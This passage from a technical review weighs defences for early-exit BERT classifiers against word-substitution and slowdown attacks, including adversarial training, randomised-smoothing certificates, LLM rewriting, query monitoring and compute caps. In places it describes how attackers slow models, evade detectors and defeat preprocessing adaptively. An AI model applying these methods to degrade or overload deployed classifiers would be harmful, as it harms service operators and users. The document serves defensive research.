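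Full-depth models now have newer adversarial training methods than A2T. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) raised BERT's accuracy under a white-box attack by 26 to 46 points on three datasets. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains models to be less sensitive to changed words and provides certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee against a defined set of changes. A2T's poor results on PABEE therefore don't show that every kind of adversarial training would fail.

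Some of these methods may not suit early exits, however. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) alters the features inside BERT during training instead of the words. On Yelp reviews, altering features at higher layers made the full-depth model more robust to TextFooler than altering them at lower layers. But a change at layer 10 never reaches the classifiers at layers 1 to 9, so they would get no adversarial training. To train them, a developer would have to alter features at lower layers too, where the method gave BERT less protection.

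## Defences that add computation at inference

Adversarial training adds computation only once, while the developer is building the model. An inference-time defence adds computation for every text, because it classifies several altered copies of the text or passes the text through another model first. Early exit is meant to reduce the computation per text, so such a defence can easily cancel out the entire saving.

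### The cost per text

Let one full pass be the computation that BERT needs to run all twelve layers on one text. An early-exit model with a speed-up of s then needs 1/s passes on average. If a defence classifies k copies of each text and also runs a second model that costs r passes, the total is

cost = k/s + r

If the second model processes every copy, it adds k × r to the computation instead of r. The table uses PABEE's average speed-up of 1.57x, and its last column is for a second model as large as BERT.

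| Copies per text | Full depth | Early exit | Early exit, with a second model on every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.27 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 64 | 164 |

With two copies, the defended early-exit model is already slower than an undefended BERT. At 100 copies, early exit still saves 36% of the computation compared with classifying the same copies without it. Adding a second model reduces that saving to 18%, because the last column would be 200 for 100 copies without early exit.

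The formula requires the speed-up on the altered copies, which may be lower than on ordinary texts because a copy with missing words gives the internal classifiers less information. If the average exit moved from layer 7.6 to layer 10, 100 copies would take 83 passes instead of 64.

Classifying ten copies instead of one adds computation but need not take ten times as long, because a graphics processor can classify many copies at once. However, the answer isn't ready until the slowest copy finishes. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of reaching the last layer, at least one of ten will reach it 89% of the time, and early exit then hardly shortens the wait.

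### Stricter exit rules

The defence that adds the least computation is to make the exit rule harder to satisfy. It lowers the speed-up but needs no extra copies or second model. The SlowBERT experiments on ALBERT show how this affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained one model per task and changed only the exit rule, so the weights should be the same in every row for a given task. "Full access" and "limited access" are the two versions of their slowdown attack.

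| Task and exit rule | Layers, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, full access | Accuracy, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, confidence 0.85 | 1.5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| SST-2, confidence 0.90 | 1.9 | 89.7% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| SST-2, confidence 0.95 | 2.3 | 90.6% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| SST-2, patience 3 | 4.3 | 90.4% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| SST-2, patience 5 | 6.4 | 91.5% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
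| SST-2, patience 7 | 8.3 | 91.8% | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| MRPC, confidence 0.85 | 4.2 | 85.3% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| MRPC, confidence 0.90 | 5.4 | 86.3% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| MRPC, confidence 0.95 | 6.7 | 85.5% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| MRPC, patience 3 | 4.7 | 82.6% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| MRPC, patience 5 | 7.1 | 86.5% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| MRPC, patience 7 | 9.1 | 87.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |

On SST-2, raising the patience from 3 to 7 cut the speed-up from 2.8x to 1.5x and added about one point of accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. On MRPC, the same change added 12 points. About four of those came from a better model, since accuracy on unaltered texts also rose, from 82.6% to 87.0%.

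The MRPC sample was probably small, since every attacked accuracy for that task matches a whole number of texts out of 150. If the sample was 150 texts, the 12-point gain amounts to 18 of them. The gain was smaller, about nine points, against the attacker with limited access.

These figures come close to a curve of robustness against speed, but the attack was designed to delay the exit and caused wrong labels only as a side effect. It also stops as soon as a text reaches the last layer, which happens sooner under a stricter exit rule. On MRPC, it made an average of 11.1 single-character edits per text at a patience of 3 and 6.4 at a patience of 7. The stricter model may have scored higher because its texts contained fewer edits.

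On SST-2, the number of edits fell from 11.4 to 7.1 and accuracy barely changed, which is a poor result for the stricter rule. Even at a patience of 3, the attack delayed the average review's exit past layer 9, so the exit rule had little effect on the answers. A real curve would need an attack that aims for wrong labels, such as TextFooler, with the same limits on word changes at every setting.

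### Voting over altered copies

A word-substitution attack depends on particular words in particular places, so voting defences disturb those words at random. They make many copies of the incoming text, alter each copy differently, classify them all and return the most common label. Researchers first developed this method, called randomised smoothing, for images.

The main versions of randomised smoothing for text differ in how they alter the copies of the input. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, swaps words for random synonyms. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces random words with BERT's mask token. Randomised substitution can also be used to detect attacks. If the majority label across the copies differs from the label for the input itself, the system treats the input as suspicious. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid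 Randomized Smoothing*, published in 2026, uses the same two kinds of noise, random replacement and masking, and describes them as widely used.

Masking is the easiest defence to analyse. Suppose an attacker has replaced two words in a 20-word review, and the defence hides 14 random words in each copy. Both replaced words are hidden in 48% of the copies. Those copies are identical to masked copies of the original review, so the attack can change the votes of at most the other 52%.

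Voting over masked copies of a text has an advantage over PABEE's patience rule. Both rely on several predictions agreeing, but PABEE's classifiers all receive the same altered text, while some of the votes come from copies in which every altered word is masked.

### From a vote to a guarantee

The same argument leads to a certificate, a proof that no change to up to d words can alter the majority label. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, give the general form. If a text has n words and each copy shows m of them, the share of copies that show at least one of d changed words is

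Δ = 1 − C(n − d, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of n. For a 20-word review:

| Words changed | Δ with 6 words visible | Δ with 2 words visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 19% |
| 3 | 68% | 28% |
| 5 | 87% | 45% |

With two categories, the label is safe if the winning share of the vote minus Δ is above one half. Suppose 95% of all possible masked copies vote "positive". With six visible words, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word, so the guarantee covers one change (0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65), but it does not cover two. With two visible words, it covers five. More masking makes each vote harder to corrupt but also less accurate, and few classifiers could reach a 95% vote after seeing only two words of each review.

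The defence cannot classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample and allows for chance. If all N sampled copies agree, the 95% lower confidence limit on the true share is 0.05 to the power 1/N, which is 0.74 for 10 copies and 0.97 for 100. Ten unanimous copies can't certify even one word in the example, because 0.74 − 0.30 is below one half. Certifying one word takes at least 14 copies, and more if the vote is not unanimous. At a speed-up of 1.57x, 14 copies take about as long as nine would without the speed-up.

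*CluCERT* draws two sets of samples, one to choose the label and one to certify it, and the classifier has to process both. If the first vote is too close, the procedure abstains. Gu and colleagues point out that abstaining creates a new target, since an attacker can produce texts that make the system abstain.

The guarantee holds for any replacement words, including ones no reader would accept as synonyms. This makes it strong but limits how many changed words it can cover. TextFooler changed about 14% of the words in Yelp reviews, or roughly 21 words in a review of average length. A model can withstand many attacks that change more words than its certificate covers, so the certified number of words is a lower bound on its robustness.

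Wang and colleagues argue that masking breaks up the meaning and grammar of a text, which weakens the certificates. Their method uses a language model to pick out the most informative words. It then makes copies of the text by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary and from word vectors, groups the copies by meaning, and counts only the votes of the largest group. They report stronger guarantees and less computation than earlier certified methods.

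Their guarantee applies to the shortened text, though. An attacker changes the text before the language model shortens it, and replacing one word might affect which words the model keeps. The shortened versions of the original and altered texts could then differ in several words.

The language model also adds to r in the cost formula. *CluCERT* calls it once per text and does not use it to generate the copies. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DiffTextPure, a design that needs more computation because a second network repairs each randomly altered copy before the classifier reads it. The last column of the cost table shows this case, where early exit affects only the smaller part of the total computation.

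### Robustness without extra work per text

Voting should be judged against defences that add computation only during training. Wang and Lin (2025) compared eight of these on full-depth models in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. The table shows their results for RoBERTa on SST-2.

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | After TextFooler | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 1x |
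| PGD on word vectors | 94.3% | 8.8% | 6.3x |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 2.6x |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4.2x |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 1.2x |
| Temperature scaling | 94.7% | 45.6% | 1.1x |
| Temperature scaling, adjusted by entropy | 94.8% | 48.9% | 1.1x |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that alter the word vectors instead of the words, and they hardly helped. Label smoothing trains the model to assign the correct label a probability below 1. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a large number during training. Wang and Lin designed the version in the last row, which varies that number with the model's uncertainty.

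If the gains from temperature scaling are real, they require little extra computation, because the model still classifies each text once (k = 1). But the method changes the model's confidence, and Wang and Lin used the attacks' default settings, so their results need the recalibration check that Raina and colleagues recommend. A developer who added temperature scaling to DeeBERT would also have to choose a new entropy threshold.

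The benchmark doesn't include any voting defence, so it can't show whether 100 copies buy more robustness than a better training method.

Training can also produce certificates. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) extends GBM, the certified training method from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. GBM limits how fast the model's output can change as the word vectors change, and S-GBT also limits how fast that rate can change. If both limits are small enough, no permitted synonym can change the predicted label. Training penalises large limits, and the finished model needs no extra copies at inference.

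Bouri and colleagues report that a small convolutional network with S-GBT scored 90.7% under the PSO attack on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics, compared with 67.3% with GBM. They call this certified accuracy, although the figure comes from running an attack. It also counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, and accuracy on unaltered texts was lower with S-GBT (63.3%) than with GBM (72.8%). As a share of all texts, the scores are about 57% and 49%, which reduces S-GBT's lead from 23 points to 8.

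On IMDB film reviews, the same conversion reverses the ranking for the convolutional network. Under the PWWS attack, S-GBT's score becomes 64% of all reviews (80.3% of 79.4%) and GBM's becomes 69% (76.3% of 90.2%). For the BiLSTM, the other network tested, S-GBT stays ahead, with 76% against 69%.

Their comparison includes one defence, SEM, that acts at inference but adds almost no computation. It replaces each word with a shared code for its group of synonyms, so swapping one synonym for another often leaves the model's input unchanged. Of the IMDB reviews that the BiLSTM classified correctly before the PWWS attack, it still classified 61.9% correctly under attack with SEM, compared with 0.2% without it. SEM's table lookup would barely affect the speed of an early-exit model. However, SEM protects only against substitutions within its own groups, and Bouri and colleagues note that many certified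 defences similarly assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

None of these certified results covers BERT. The formulas in *S-GBT* are specific to convolutional networks and LSTMs, and a developer would need new ones for BERT's attention layers.

### Rewriting the text first

A defence can try to repair the text instead of voting over damaged copies. Coalson and colleagues tested this on PastFuture with 50 texts from each of two tasks, after altering the texts with their slowdown attack, WAFFLE. They pasted the altered texts into ChatGPT with the request "Can you fix all of these?" and classified the corrected versions.

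| Task | Accuracy: attacked → rewritten | Average exit: attacked → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 54% → 66% | 11.5 → 7.5 |
| QQP | 56% → 80% | 9.6 → 7.1 |

In the main experiments, PastFuture exited at about layer 6.5 on unaltered MNLI texts and 6.3 on QQP. ChatGPT therefore removed roughly three quarters or more of the layers the attack had added. It restored a smaller share of the lost accuracy, which had been 86% on MNLI and 92% on QQP before the attack. With 50 texts per task, the accuracy gains amount to 6 more correct answers on MNLI and 12 on QQP.

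Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, had almost no effect. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 56% to 58% on MNLI and from 54% to 58% on QQP, while the average exit moved by at most 0.1 of a layer. The task names are probably swapped, since the starting values for MNLI match those for QQP in the ChatGPT experiment and vice versa, but this does not change the conclusion.

Grammarly failed even though most of the altered texts that Coalson and colleagues examined had verbs that didn't agree with their subjects, which suggests that bad grammar isn't the main cause of the slowdown. ChatGPT can also replace a word that is grammatical but makes no sense in context, which may be why it did better. Coalson and colleagues say they don't know which of its abilities mattered.

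The effect was measured only on attacked texts, but a rewriter might also change unattacked ones. On CoLA, it would correct the errors that the classifier is meant to detect.

Correcting a text with a language model takes far more computation than it saves. For an operator who doesn't want to send private texts to ChatGPT, Coalson and colleagues suggest a model such as Vicuna-13B, which has 13 billion parameters to BERT's 110 million. Computation per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so reading a text would take as much computation as about 120 passes of BERT, and writing the corrected version would take about as much again. On MNLI, the correction saved four layers, or a third of one pass.

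Even a small rewriter would be unlikely to save time. The classifier still needs 7.5 layers for a rewritten MNLI text, or 0.63 of a full pass, so the rewriter would have to take less than 0.37 of a pass to be faster than running all twelve layers. Coalson and colleagues accept that the defences they tried take longer than the undefended model and describe the experiment as exploratory. Rewriting makes more sense as a way to recover accuracy, which running every layer doesn't do, but they didn't test it against attacks designed to cause wrong labels.

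An operator could save money by rewriting only the texts that reach the last layer, but an attacker would then gain much more by forcing texts to that layer. Each such text would take about 240 passes, compared with at most one without the rewriter.

A defence that changes the input also has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Gu and colleagues' DefQ, a defence for early-exit image networks, uses a modified form of JPEG compression to remove the changes that DeepSloth makes. It restored the share of images that exit early to at least 85% on three networks. Gu and colleagues expected such defences to withstand attackers who adapt to them.

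Gu and colleagues report a later experiment that contradicts this. In the system they used, a small device answers when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a server. Attackers who included the preprocessing in their search defeated all twelve kinds, including JPEG compression and added noise, and at least 99.8% of the attacked images went to the server again. An attacker could similarly search for words that remain harmful after ChatGPT has rewritten them. Nobody appears to have tried this against an early-exit text classifier.

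### Watching for slow queries

Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs get past the early exits unusually often. Inference already determines where each text exits, so this adds almost no computation.

The SAME attack on DeeBERT raised the share of SST-2 reviews needing at least eleven layers from 3% to 77%. At those rates, if the reviews are independent, an operator who flags anyone with three or more such reviews out of ten would catch the attacker more than 99.9% of the time and wrongly flag about 3 in 1,000 ordinary users.

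Real users are less uniform, so someone who writes long, mixed reviews would trigger more alarms than the average suggests. An attacker could open many accounts or hide each slow text among ordinary ones, although sending nine ordinary texts for every slow one would remove most of the damage.

Exit depth is a poor signal for detecting attacks that only aim for a wrong label. TextFooler made DeeBERT exit slightly sooner on QQP, so the altered texts would look like easy ones. The search for a successful text may be easier to detect than the text itself, because TextFooler sends the model well over a hundred versions of one review. An operator could look for runs of nearly identical queries, but wouldn't see them if the attacker ran the search on a copy of the model.

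Gu and colleagues are sceptical of detectors in general, because an attacker can use a detector's mistakes to refine the attack. They cite an attack on reasoning models that evaded three detectors more than 98% of the time. Those detectors examined prompts and generated text, so the figure may not apply to detectors that examine exit depths.

### Caps and fixed depth

A compute cap limits the computation for each input without trying to identify attackers. An early-exit classifier already has a cap, because no text can go beyond the last layer, but the operator could lower it. In the PCEE-BERT measurements, a BERT that stopped every text at layer 9 lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on both MNLI and SST-2. With a cap at that layer, even the most demanding text would use 0.75 of a full pass instead of 1.

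With a cap at layer 9, the classifier there would decide every text that had not exited earlier. An attacker would need to fool that classifier instead of the one at layer 12, and no one seems to have measured which is easier to fool. The cap could also reduce accuracy on particular kinds of difficult text even if average accuracy hardly changes. Gu and colleagues raise this as a question of fairness, because a cap harms people whose legitimate inputs need more computation.

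Limits on each user, or on all users together, protect the service instead of the individual text. In a test that Gu and colleagues describe on the device-and-server system, giving each sender an allowance didn't help when the attacker used many identities. Adding a limit on total requests from unidentified senders cut the delay for the slowest 1% of normal requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified senders, up from 2.8%. The device had to answer the rejected requests itself, and the system's estimated accuracy over all legitimate requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

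Running every text through all twelve layers removes the slowdown problem completely, but it also gives up all the computation that early exit saves. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a measure of attack success that divides the extra computation an attack causes by the computation the efficient model normally saves. For ALBERT on SST-2, SlowBERT's success by this measure was 64% at a patience of 3 and 88% at a patience of 7. Switching early exit off is equivalent to a success of 100% on every text, including those from ordinary users.

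Even under SlowBERT's full attack, the model ran 2.8 fewer layers per review than a full-depth model at a patience of 3, and 0.5 fewer at a patience of 7. An operator who expects only occasional attacks is therefore better off keeping early exit, provided there are enough servers for the worst case.

Fixed depth also hides the exit layer from attacks that time the responses, such as the limited-access version of SlowBERT. Delaying every answer until a full-depth model would have finished hides it too. The delay keeps the saving in computation and loses only the faster response, which suits an operator who mainly wants to save energy. It doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the texts on another model.

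None of these measures makes the classifier more accurate under attack. Full-depth BERT and ALBERT both fell below 10% accuracy on MNLI under TextFooler, so an operator worried about wrong labels also needs a different defence.

### Combining voting with early exit

Text correction, by ChatGPT or a grammar checker, is the only kind of inference-time defence in these studies that researchers tested on an early-exit text classifier for both accuracy and speed. No published experiment appears to combine early exit with SAFER, RanMASK or a similar voting defence. The closest method that Gu and colleagues mention is SQUAD (2026), which runs several early-exit networks and stops once enough of them agree. It reduced latency by up to 70.6%, but its resistance to slowdown attacks is unknown. Gu and colleagues report no defence that has passed a test against a slowdown attacker who adapts to it.

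The combination could be worthwhile because early exit allows more votes with the same computation. For the 20-word review with six visible words, a full-depth model with enough computation for ten passes can classify ten copies, which is too few to certify the prediction against a single changed word. With the same computation, an early-exit model that runs 1.57x faster can classify 15. If all 15 agree, the lower limit on the vote is 0.82, and the guarantee holds because 0.82 − 0.30 is just above one half.

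This works only if the masked copies still exit early and still get the right label. The certificate requires 14 copies, so the speed-up on masked text would have to be at least 1.4x. One could test this by running the same trained DeeBERT on masked copies with its exits on and then off, using the same total computation in each case. TextFooler would have to attack the majority vote directly, because texts that fool a single prediction may fail to fool the vote for reasons unrelated to early exit.
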